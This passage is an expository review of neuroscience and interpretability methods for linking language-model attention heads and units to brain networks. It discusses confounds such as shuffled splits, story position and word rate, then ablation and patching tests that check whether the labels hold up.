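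Contiguous splits keep each passage, sentence or story entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. With these splits, the artificial features score zero because the regression has learned nothing about the coordinates of a new passage. GPT-2 XL's scores fell but remained significantly above zero.

The choice of split also changed the ranking of the layers. For the passages, the scores of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers on shuffled splits correlated negatively with their scores on contiguous splits (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens). The early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers with contiguous ones. Ranking attention heads with shuffled splits might likewise put them in nearly the reverse order. The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared among models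 that use context.

The way sentences were represented affected comparisons between models even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues represented each passage sentence by its last token, one-directional transformers such as GPT-2 significantly outperformed two-directional ones such as BERT in 51 per cent of comparisons. The figure fell below 10 per cent when they used the average or the sum of the tokens instead.

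The BERT study did not split its recordings, so it avoids the problem of shuffled splits. It is less clear whether Parra's scores for attention heads do. Parra used five-fold cross-validation on 243 sentences from 72 of the passages in the Pereira dataset. Neighbouring brain responses can resemble one another even when there is only one per sentence, so anyone relying on the scores should check whether the folds kept each passage together.

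### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits can't rule out explanations based on features that recur in every passage or story. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) had already used such features in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* to explain why untrained models predict brain responses to the Pereira passages well. In an untrained GPT-2 XL, a nonlinear function turns values that average zero into values that average slightly above zero. When researchers add up the vectors of a sentence's tokens, this surplus grows with every token, so the sum reflects the sentence's length. The position vectors are random, but they make the vectors of sentences at the same place in different passages similar. Sentence length and position accounted for 98 and 100 per cent of what the untrained model explained in the dataset's two experiments.

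Hadidi and colleagues extended this to all three datasets. For the passages, they used the number of words in each sentence and its place in the passage. For the stories, they used the number of words per image and several series that rise at the start and then stay flat. They measured how much of a language model's success these features account for as

1 − [R²(simple features + model) − R²(simple features)] / R²(model)

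Suppose the model explains 4 per cent of the variance on its own, the simple features explain 3 per cent, and the two together explain 4.4 per cent. The model adds 1.4 percentage points to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for 65 per cent (1 − 1.4/4) of what the model explains.

| | Pereira passages | Fedorenko sentences | Blank stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 XL, shuffled splits: share explained by closeness in time | Over 80% | Over 50% | Nearly 100% |
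| Trained GPT-2 XL, contiguous splits: share explained by position and word rate | Over 85%, with static word vectors added | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Untrained GPT-2 XL, contiguous splits: share explained by position and word rate | Over 98% | Over 98% | Over 98% |

For the sentences, position and word rate alone predicted brain activity about as well as trained models that use context, and for the stories they predicted it better. They did worse than the trained models on the passages, where they only matched static word vectors. Adding those vectors closed most of the gap. Adding GPT-2 XL to all of these features significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4 per cent of voxels. The results were similar for three other language models, including a relative of BERT.

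The figure for the trained model on the stories is less informative than it looks, because GPT-2 XL explained very little there. Feghhi and colleagues found that it did no better than chance, and Hadidi and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unstable when the denominator is near zero. Still, the story recordings show that filtering out slow fluctuations may not remove position signals. They contained no fluctuations longer than about two minutes, yet they still had position signals at the start of each story.

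The untrained result is more conclusive because it holds in all three datasets and the untrained model made no significant contribution in any voxel, electrode or region. It removes a reason to think that the transformer architecture is brain-like before training. It also means that an untrained BERT would be a weak control on its own, because a trained unit could correlate better with brain activity than the untrained model does, and most of that correlation could still come from word frequency or other simple properties of words.

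Hadidi and colleagues obtained vectors for sentence structure by averaging GPT-2 XL's vectors over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words. Position and word rate accounted for over 80 per cent of what these vectors explained of the brain responses to the passages. A head labelled for grammar could therefore match a language area because it tracks the sentence's length or position rather than its grammar.

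However, a position effect isn't always trivial. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the original researchers linked to the construction of sentence meaning. Because a word count rises too, regressing out position would remove part of the response that the researcher wants to explain. These recordings can't separate the effect of position from that of constructing meaning.

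### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, the first author of the paper on the Narratives collection, replied to an early version of the study in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). Nastase agreed that shuffled splits are a mistake but worried that readers would reject all research that uses language models to predict brain activity, even though many studies had avoided the mistake. Caucheteux and colleagues used contiguous splits, as did the study of attention heads by Kumar and colleagues, which Nastase co-authored. Huth's laboratory usually tests on a separate story, and Toneva and colleagues kept scanner runs apart in a 2022 study. Nastase called this list a biased selection, but the published paper by Hadidi and colleagues supports the general point. Of the 28 studies with other recordings that it reviewed, only one used shuffled splits.

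Nastase also objected that the three datasets are unusual because they have few participants, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages rather than engaging stories. The analysis covers only areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. These areas may stay uniformly active throughout a sentence, which leaves little variation for a language model to predict. Switching between text and blank screens can also produce large changes in brain activity unrelated to the content of the text.

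The published paper addresses much of this. It limits its conclusions to the three datasets, discusses the choice of brain areas, and says that larger studies that use stories often find a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. Its title changed from "Illusions of alignment" to "Spurious alignment", which "can emerge" from poor methods.

The reply is convincing about splits but less so about position. Nastase notes that many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate, and that Kumar and colleagues also controlled for speech sounds and silence. None of these controls represents position in the story, so a study can use contiguous splits and control for speech rate but still leave position uncontrolled. Hadidi and colleagues found that few studies had considered position.

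### Jia's two verdicts

In May 2026, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared six small language models with much stricter controls. The recordings came from electrodes in or on the brain (Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG) and from magnetoencephalography, or MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head (MEG-MASC). Each model had to beat a baseline of simple features, such as word timing, as well as the best of these controls:

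| Control | Simpler explanation under test |
|---|---|
| Random features with as many dimensions | A large regression is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Random features with the same autocorrelation | Both series change slowly |
| The model's features, shifted in time | Slow trends line up at any delay |
| Context restarted at every sentence | Earlier sentences contribute nothing |
| Context in reverse order | Context helps whatever its direction |
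| Layer labels swapped | It doesn't matter which layer the features come from |
| Words in shuffled order | Word choice is enough without word order |
| Blocks of the story in shuffled order | Only structure within a block matters |

None of the 146 configurations of model, recording and analysis passed, even when judged on prediction alone. The raw results had looked better because in 196 of 414 comparisons the model beat the baseline but lost to the best control. The method could detect some real signals. It detected the similarity between two runs of Brain Treebank in 744 of 864 comparisons, and an artificial signal passed every stage.

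Jia's June preprint used the same three sets of recordings, and 67 of its 432 configurations met the predictive criterion. Those 67 were 23 per cent of the configurations that used electrode recordings, and none of the 144 MEG configurations met the criterion.

The June preprint does not refer to the earlier one, so readers have to infer why their conclusions differ. One reason is probably that 134 of the 146 configurations in May used MEG, compared with only a third of those in June. At June's pass rate, only about three of the 12 electrode configurations in May would have passed, so finding none does not strongly contradict the June result. The June preprint also added two models, but 50 of its 67 successes came from the six models already tested in May.

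The two preprints agree more closely when the results are averaged by participant. In the June preprint, the averages for all three sets of recordings were still below the best control. In the typical successful configuration for Podcast ECoG, only one of eight participants had a positive average, and the typical proportion was even lower for Brain Treebank. Also, 18 of the 67 successes came from the embedding layer, before any attention head has moved information. These results only weakly support matching attention heads to the brain.

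The two preprints are also limited evidence against it. Neither tests brain networks measured with fMRI, and electrodes and MEG don't record the slow haemodynamic response. Jia left the Narratives recordings out of the main evidence because the available files lacked the required controls. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Jia also acknowledges that strict controls can remove real responses to language.

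Another of Jia's criteria, also useful for anchors, follows the logic of a study that compared vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching videos. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling and colleagues, 2026) found that each brain area has a characteristic pattern of relationships with the others, which was highly stable between people. Even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce this pattern, and models that seemed equally similar to one area differed sharply on this test. For an anchor, the researcher can compare the unit's correlations with all the other networks to the anchor network's own correlations with them. A unit that matches the language network only because both track speech rate might correlate more strongly with the auditory network than the language network does.

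### Evidence that training on language matters

Simple timing features can't easily explain why the same architecture does better after training on language. *Topoformer* (2025) compared a modified BERT with activity in the language network and in areas related to movement. The trained model aligned significantly with the language network and much less with the movement areas. An untrained version aligned somewhat with the language network, but the alignment varied greatly between participants and wasn't significant. Kumar and colleagues likewise found no significant correspondence between heads, grammar and brain areas in an untrained BERT. Parra's models of protein sequences scored close to zero.

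*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to lose their alignment with brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models whose training accounted for confounds but preserved the alignment. This suggests that at least some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language.

These findings are compatible with those of Hadidi and colleagues, who also found that models with context consistently outperform static word vectors. But models learn many things from training, including which words are common and which occur together. Dependence on training therefore rules out explanations based only on architecture or timing, but not those based on word frequency or topic. The protein models have a similar limitation. There is no reason to expect them to give similar vectors to two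 sentences on the same topic, so they would score poorly even if neighbouring sentences had leaked between the training and test sets.

### What to remove, and in what order

The researcher should first avoid the confounds that come from processing the text, by giving the model a fixed number of preceding tokens and leaving out images without words. In a long story, it is also sensible to drop the first 100 seconds. The remaining features can then go into a regression in this order:

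1. Slow drift and position: the same slow-drift filter that cleaned the recordings, the time since the start of the story, a few series that rise at the start and then stay flat, and the position within any text segment.
2. Pauses and speech rate: the proportion of silence in each image and the number of words and speech sounds.
3. Sound level, measured from the audio file.
4. Word length and word frequency, averaged over the words in the image.
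5. Static word vectors, such as GloVe, if the label is meant to describe something that depends on context.

Each step keeps the features from earlier steps. The order doesn't affect the final result, but it determines how variation that several features share is attributed among them. Starting with the features least related to language is the cautious choice for a label about language.

The researcher regresses these features out of both the unit's series and the network's, and correlates what remains. This is the partial correlation from earlier, with more than one series held constant. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.42 with a network, and word rate has correlations of 0.8 with the unit and 0.5 with the network. The partial correlation is

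(0.42 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √[(1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.25)] ≈ 0.04

Almost nothing is left, so "speech rate" would be a better label for this unit than the network's function.

Each nuisance series also needs a correction for the haemodynamic response. A standard curve with slightly wrong timing would leave some of the word-rate effect in the network's series, so it is safer to include copies of each nuisance series at several delays. But ten features at four delays make 40 series, while "Pie Man" contains only about as much information as 79 independent images, so the regression could remove real signal along with the confounds. It is better to fit the nuisance weights on several other stories, with a penalty for large weights, and apply them to the story under test. The permutation test has to use the same corrected series.

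Any of these results would sink an anchor:

- The correlation that remains is no higher than the best matches in scrambled data.
- The nuisance features predict the network in a new story just as well without the unit as with it.
- Another network becomes the unit's best match once the nuisance features are gone.
- The match depends on the first 100 seconds of the story.
- Units in untrained copies of the model match the network equally well.

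A correlation that disappears at step 4 or 5 is harder to judge, because word frequency and word meaning are part of language. The label may be overstated rather than completely wrong. Speech rate can also vary with meaning, such as when a speaker slows down at the important moments of a story. Regression can't separate the two if they always vary together.

In that case, the researcher needs recordings in which the suspected feature doesn't vary. Toneva and Wehbe studied people who read *Harry Potter* one word every half second, so their recordings have a constant word rate and no speaker's voice. If a unit keeps the same anchor in these recordings, neither speech rate nor loudness can explain the match.

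## Inferring what a unit computes, and checking by intervention

A match between a unit and a brain network is still only a correlation, even if it passes all these checks. Liu and colleagues inferred what a unit computes from both the kinds of words that activate it most strongly and the known functions of its anchor.

### From word pairs to a label

For each unit, they proceeded as follows:

1. In each of the three text segments, find the 500 query-key pairs with the largest products in the unit's dimension. This gives 1,500 pairs.
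2. Tag every token with one of 15 parts of speech, or as one of the two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a segment.
3. Sort the pairs into the 17 × 17 possible combinations, such as a noun as the query and a pronoun as the key.
4. Label the unit with the most common combination.
5. For selected units, relate the tags to what neuroscientists know about the areas in the anchor network.

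Liu and colleagues' main example is dimension 51 of head 2 in layer 8, whose match with network 126 was the strongest in "Pie Man". In its 1,500 query-key pairs, 30 per cent of the queries were nouns and 20 per cent were verbs, while 23 per cent of the keys were pronouns and 22 per cent were punctuation. Network 126 combines language areas with the default mode network. The researchers suggested that working out whom a pronoun like "she" refers to may recruit the default mode network because that network helps to retrieve memories.

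This conclusion about the brain assumes that the unit resolves pronouns. An interpretability researcher would need evidence for that, and the tags don't fit it very well. In an attention head, the query token receives information from the key token. A head that resolves "she" would normally have the pronoun as the query and the noun as the key, as with "her" and "reporter" in the earlier example. Here the nouns are the queries, so information would flow from the pronoun to the noun. BERT attends in both directions, so this might still help it keep track of a character, but that is a different operation from resolving a pronoun. Punctuation is also nearly as common as pronouns among the keys, and the interpretation doesn't account for it.

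Another example shows how little the brain network constrains the label. Dimension 59 of head 8 in layer 1 and dimension 43 of head 9 in layer 3 both match network 121, which covers auditory and language areas. The layer 1 unit most often links nouns with nouns, although these make up only 13.5 per cent of its pairs. The layer 3 unit has a more even mixture of tags. Liu and colleagues connected the nouns with specialised language areas and took the mixture as a sign of general language processing, so they described the two units differently even though both match the same network.

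### Base rates and repeated tokens

The share of nouns among a unit's strongest pairs means little without the share of nouns in the whole story, which Liu and colleagues do not report. A simple correction is to divide one by the other:

lift = share of the tag in the strongest pairs / share of the tag in the text

If 20 per cent of the story's tokens are nouns, a share of 30 per cent gives a lift of 1.5. If 30 per cent are nouns, the lift is 1 and the unit has no preference for them. Base rates might also explain why more units had pronoun labels in "Shapes" than in "Pie Man", because a story with more pronouns gives every unit more pronoun pairs, even a unit that responds to tokens at random.

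Combinations of tags need a similar correction. Nouns make up 30.2 per cent of the queries and pronouns make up 23.1 per cent of the keys, so about 7 per cent of the pairs would combine the two even if the unit had no tendency to match nouns with pronouns.

The 1,500 pairs also provide less evidence than 1,500 independent pairs would. The largest products come from tokens with extreme query and key numbers, so the same few tokens recur. For example, 25 queries and 20 keys can form 500 pairs. Suppose 75 query tokens supply all 1,500 pairs equally, and 20 per cent of the story's tokens are nouns. A noun share of 30 per cent among the queries would then be about 2.2 standard deviations above the expected value, but treating the pairs as independent would make it almost 10.

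A large product also doesn't mean that the head links the two words. If dimension 51 adds 5 to a score and the other 63 dimensions subtract 8, the head may give the pair almost no attention. It would be better to tag the pairs with the highest attention weights in the whole head, count each token once, and compare the result with the base rates. This doesn't need brain recordings, so the researcher can use thousands of new texts instead of one seven-minute story.

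### One network, many functions

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area is a reverse inference, which Toneva and Wehbe warned against. Bayes' rule shows how much such an inference can establish:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

In an invented example, listeners resolve a difficult pronoun during 10 per cent of the images, and a network is active during 80 per cent of those images and 60 per cent of the others. When the network is active, the probability that listeners are resolving a difficult pronoun is 0.08/0.62, or 13 per cent, barely higher than the original 10. If the network were active in only 5 per cent of the other images, the probability would be 64 per cent. Inferring the process from the network's activity therefore depends on how often the network is active without it.

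The default mode network is active in many situations. In "Shapes", Liu and colleagues also describe it as combining new information with what listeners already know. Its areas lie close to those of the theory of mind network, which *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) describes as involved in reasoning about other people's mental states. Passages with many pronouns are often about people, so network 126 might respond to what the characters are thinking, whether or not listeners have trouble with the pronouns.

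The most common "Pie Man" anchor is an even clearer example of why it is risky to infer a process from a brain area. It includes the visual word form area, so a researcher who made that inference would conclude that the participants were reading, when they were listening to a story.

Reverse inference is much safer for the language network. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, this network responds only weakly to meaningless non-words, and people with damage confined to it can lose linguistic abilities while largely keeping arithmetic and general reasoning. But "language" is a nearly useless label for an attention head in a language model, because almost every head processes language.

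Databases of published results can at least make the choice of function less arbitrary. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defined brain regions with Neurosynth. For a given term, Neurosynth maps how reliably studies that mention the term report activity at each voxel. Someone labelling network 126 could compare it with the maps for dozens of terms instead of citing one study about pronouns.

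A correlation can also be reliable without reflecting a shared process. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, examined a finding that the length of a model's written reasoning predicts how long people take to solve the same problems. When they made the model's reasoning longer or shorter, its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. Only this intervention revealed that length had little to do with solving the problems. They suggest that the correlation arose because the model had learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

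### Turning the label into a prediction

The pronoun example makes a prediction that a researcher could test without a scanner. If head 2 in layer 8 resolves pronouns, disabling it should impair BERT on sentences that require this more than on similar sentences that don't. BERT learned to fill gaps in text, so the test can use gaps:

| Sentence | Choice | Information that must reach the gap |
|---|---|---|
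| The queen who met the guards blamed ___. | herself / himself | The noun's gender, to choose a pronoun |
| The ___ who met the guards blamed herself. | queen / king | The pronoun's gender, to choose a noun |
| The queen who met the guards ___ tired. | was / were | The noun's number, to choose a verb |
| The ___ who met the guards was tired. | queen / queens | The verb's number, to choose a noun |

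The sentence with a gap for "herself" is a case of ordinary pronoun resolution. The sentence with a gap for "queen" fits the unit's tags better, because in it information flows from a pronoun to a noun. The two sentences with "was" require links between distant words but no pronouns.

With several hundred sentences of each type, the researcher would:

1. Measure how strongly BERT prefers the correct word, as log P(correct) − log P(wrong).
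2. Disable the head and measure the preference again.
3. Subtract the average drop on the verb sentences from the average drop on the pronoun sentences.
4. Repeat with other heads, to see whether the difference is unusually large for this one.

If the preference drops equally for pronouns and verbs, the head links distant words in general. If it also drops on unrelated sentences, the intervention has probably damaged the model as a whole.

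The other 11 heads in layer 8 are the fairest comparison, but there are too few of them. Even if head 2 has the largest effect of the 12, its rank gives a p-value of 1/12, or about 0.08. If the comparison includes layers 7 and 9 and head 2 still ranks first, the p-value falls to 1/36, or about 0.03.

Researchers often disable a head by setting its output to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that this can push a model's activity outside its normal range and impair it in ways unrelated to the head's function. Replacing the output with its average disrupts the model less. A more specific test, called activation patching, replaces the output with the one the head produced for another sentence. If a researcher inserts the head's output from a version of the sentence about a king, and BERT then gives "himself" the higher probability,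 the head carries information about whom the pronoun refers to.

These interventions test the whole head, but Liu and colleagues labelled one of its dimensions. To test that dimension, the researcher could fix its query value at the average and leave the other 63 unchanged, though the effect would probably be small, and single dimensions are partly arbitrary. Finding no effect wouldn't prove that the head is unrelated to pronouns, because other heads may perform the same function. Disabling several heads with similar attention patterns at once would help test for this.

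Even a clear effect would not explain the match with the brain, since the head could resolve pronouns but correlate with network 126 for another reason. The researcher would also have to check whether the correlation comes from the parts of the story with pronouns to resolve.

### Removing the most brain-like heads

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the heads most similar to the brain are the ones a model needs. It used eye-movement recordings and electroencephalograms (EEG), which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, from people completing sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters completed the same patterns in words.

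The task has eight patterns, which form 28 pairs. Using representational similarity analysis, the researchers measured how much a head's outputs differed between the two patterns in each pair, and did the same for EEG signals over the front of the scalp. The head's brain score was the rank correlation between the two sets of 28 differences. The researchers also used patching to estimate how much each head contributes to the correct answer. Brain scores and these estimates were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across the models.

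They then set heads to zero in order of various scores and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most according to patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the pattern across languages and formats | 20.7 | 19.5% |
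| The most brain-like | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Those that attend to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Those that attend to the symbol that occurs only once | 0.3 at most | – |

The last two kinds of head came from an analysis of the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B. In all 17 models, heads that attend to the unique symbol, which Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, also attend to where people looked. Yet removing them did less damage on average than removing random heads. The match with gaze is ambiguous, because in five of the eight patterns the unique symbol is also the answer.

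On seven of eight further tests in Llama-3.1-70B, removing novelty heads also did less damage than removing random heads typically did. One of these seven tests required working out what an expression refers to. This experiment is close to the proposed pronoun test, but the researchers selected the heads for their attention patterns rather than for matching a brain network.

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The random heads could come from any layer, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-70B, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect which layers the heads were in.

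The brain score also relies on only 28 differences between EEG waveforms, which may reflect eye movements and the difficulty of the patterns as well as reasoning. A comparison with fMRI networks recorded during a story could identify different heads. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that brain-like heads are important. The same caution applies to the correspondence Kumar and colleagues found between grammar and brain areas, since they did not disable the heads.

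### Disabling units that respond to language

AlKhamissi and colleagues had more success selecting units a different way. Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a localizer, a short experiment that compares brain activity for sentences and lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. Each unit was a single number in a layer's output, which gave 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

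In ten models, disabling the selected units, 0.125 per cent of the total, clearly impaired performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. When the researchers disabled 1 per cent, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". Small sets of the selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random sets did. The method was less successful for other brain systems. Localizers for reasoning found units with a specific effect in only three of the ten models, and localizers for thinking about other people found them in only four.

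The tests included Winograd NLI, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Disabling the language units affected performance on this test much less than it affected judgements of grammar or sentiment. This might mean that interpreting pronouns depends on other units, but small models often score near chance on Winograd problems, which leaves little room for a decline.

The objection to zero-ablation is particularly serious here because a few numbers in a layer's output can be far larger than the rest, and setting them to zero may disrupt every later layer. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* suggests that the localizer may have found such outliers rather than a language network. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a comparison with the least active units, but units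 as active as the localized ones would control for this problem better.

The number of disabled units also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located units that respond to grammatical agreement, such as that between "queen" and "was". Disabling 0.5 per cent of all units reduced performance by 5.3 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for random units. Disabling 5 per cent reduced it by 15.2 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for random units, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units the researchers chose.

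Labels based on parts of speech can pass this kind of test. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified neurons in Llama-3 associated with particular parts of speech and disabled them. Disabling the verb neurons changed 46.3 per cent of the verb tags, while disabling random neurons changed 4.5 per cent. For nouns, the figures were 22.3 and 4.9 per cent. The BERT study did not include an equivalent check.

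To show that two sets of units have different functions, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which disabling each set mainly harms its own task. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for one between English and Chinese in 17 models. Disabling the units selective for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17, but disabling the units selective for English harmed English more in only five. The results also depended on how unit importance was measured. Researchers who label attention heads by the brain networks they match should expect similar problems, and should test heads with different labels on each other's tasks.

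### Changing the alignment instead of the head

Researchers can also reduce a model's similarity to the brain and test which abilities get worse. For *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva took BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama and added a part to each that predicted fMRI recordings from the model's vectors. They trained the rest of the model to make these predictions fail while it continued to learn from text. The control models were trained the same way but with the fMRI images in a random order, so the training did not push them to lose information related to the brain.

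The researchers compared the models on more than 200 datasets by training small classifiers on their vectors. The decline mentioned earlier was significant on average. It was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it was not quite significant with one set of recordings (p = 0.055) and inconsistent with the other. The average differences within individual areas, such as syntax and meaning, were not significant. In a complementary experiment, models trained to predict brain activity more accurately outperformed the controls.

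This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't identify any heads. The training can change the whole model and remove any information that helps predict the recordings, including simple properties such as word frequency. Losing that information could harm performance on linguistic tests without any loss of brain-like processing. Researchers could compare the altered models with their controls head by head and then patch the heads that changed most.

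In *Encoding Brain Regions with Sentiment-Relevant Circuits in LLMs*, Sagimbayeva and Dong (2025) started from heads with a known function, asking whether heads that process sentiment help a model to predict brain activity. To find these heads, they wrote altered versions of 92 sentences from the *Harry Potter* chapter, for instance changing "hated" to "loved". They then replaced each head's output with its output for the altered sentence and selected the heads whose replacement lowered accuracy by more than 5 per cent.

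Replacing these heads reduced the model's ability to predict activity in language areas more than replacing random heads did, but the difference was not significant. Unexpectedly, replacing random heads slightly but significantly improved the predictions.

The selection of heads was probably unreliable. The best of their three models classified 64 of the 92 sentences correctly, only one more than it would have by always answering "negative". They ran the brain comparison with a different model, tuned for sentiment, which labelled most sentences positive even though most were negative. A drop of 5 per cent is only a few sentences. The design would be more useful with heads whose function researchers have already established, such as those in the circuit for identifying indirect objects.

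Changes in brain alignment are hard to interpret after a large intervention. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disabled the 1 per cent of parameters most important across several languages, which made the models several orders of magnitude worse at predicting the next word. If a model has almost stopped processing language, a worse match with the brain does not show what the disabled parameters did.

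### Brain-network methods without brain recordings

Some researchers apply the methods of brain-network research directly to language models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis to group the outputs of feed-forward layers into "functional networks", then disabled the units in these networks.

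In a GPT-2 tuned to classify news articles, disabling one network of 36 of the 9,216 units lowered accuracy from 86 to 57 per cent, while disabling another of 72 units lowered it only to 85 per cent. Disabling all ten networks, less than 2 per cent of the units, lowered it to 56 per cent, while disabling a random 15 per cent of units left it at 85 per cent. Disabling the ten networks together harmed performance on all eight tasks tested, including grammar, sentiment and question answering. Some of the units are clearly important, but the study does not show that the networks have separate functions.

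In the two larger models, accuracy often fell to exactly zero, even on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. The researchers report random controls only for GPT-2.

Li and colleagues tested whether their communities of attention heads recover known mechanisms. They used ordinary text to find communities in GPT-2 Small, then compared them with the indirect-object circuit, whose 26 heads earlier researchers had sorted into seven roles through interventions. Between 81 and 85 per cent of these heads were in the main community for their role, compared with about 66 per cent when the researchers shuffled the roles and 70 per cent in a model with random weights. The difference between the trained and random models is about three or four heads.

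A measure that also takes into account how well the communities separate different roles gave 0.37 to 0.41 for the trained model, compared with about 0.17 when the roles were shuffled. The communities thus partly recovered the roles without any information about the task. They don't show what each community does, and Li and colleagues recommend using them to suggest circuits that researchers can then test by intervention.

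Li and colleagues cite a proposal for "functional network fingerprints", which uses networks from independent component analysis to predict a model's origin. Their own comparison supports the general idea, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads but clearly different patterns of connections between heads. A fingerprint can identify a model even if no one knows what its networks compute, so it does not need labels from the brain.

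Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) also produced labels without brain data in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They split a model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, clustered the features into 270 groups, and described each group from the texts that activated it. The descriptions were better than three simpler methods at predicting which new texts would activate a group. Suppressing groups linked to an ability also reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did. Sun and colleagues used brain recordings only afterwards, when they predicted cortical activity from the groups.

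### What brain recordings could add

Brain recordings may be most useful as an external check on broad changes in a model. Sourati and colleagues used prompts or further training to specialise three models in six domains, such as numbers, space and social life. They then tested whether each specialised version predicted activity in the brain region for its domain better than the other five did. The matching versions ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and recordings, and significantly so in 12.

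The effect was small. Across the settings tested, the matching version had an average rank of about 2.95, where 1 is best and chance is 3.5. Choosing the best settings would by itself have given about 3.19. Models specialised in topics such as typewriter restoration did not show a comparable effect, so the result is not just a side effect of changing the prompt. But it concerns whole models and six broad domains, which is much coarser than identifying a single head that resolves pronouns.

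Researchers could test whether brain data improve on labels from text alone for single heads. They would disable each head of a language model in turn and record how much the model's performance drops on a wide range of tasks. They would then fit two statistical models to predict these drops. The first would use the head's layer, its attention patterns and the words that activate it, and the second would also use the head's correlations with brain networks. If the second predicts the drops better for heads that neither has seen, the brain recordings contain useful information about what heads do. Otherwise, the recordings add nothing to the labels for this purpose, even if the heads closely match the brain.
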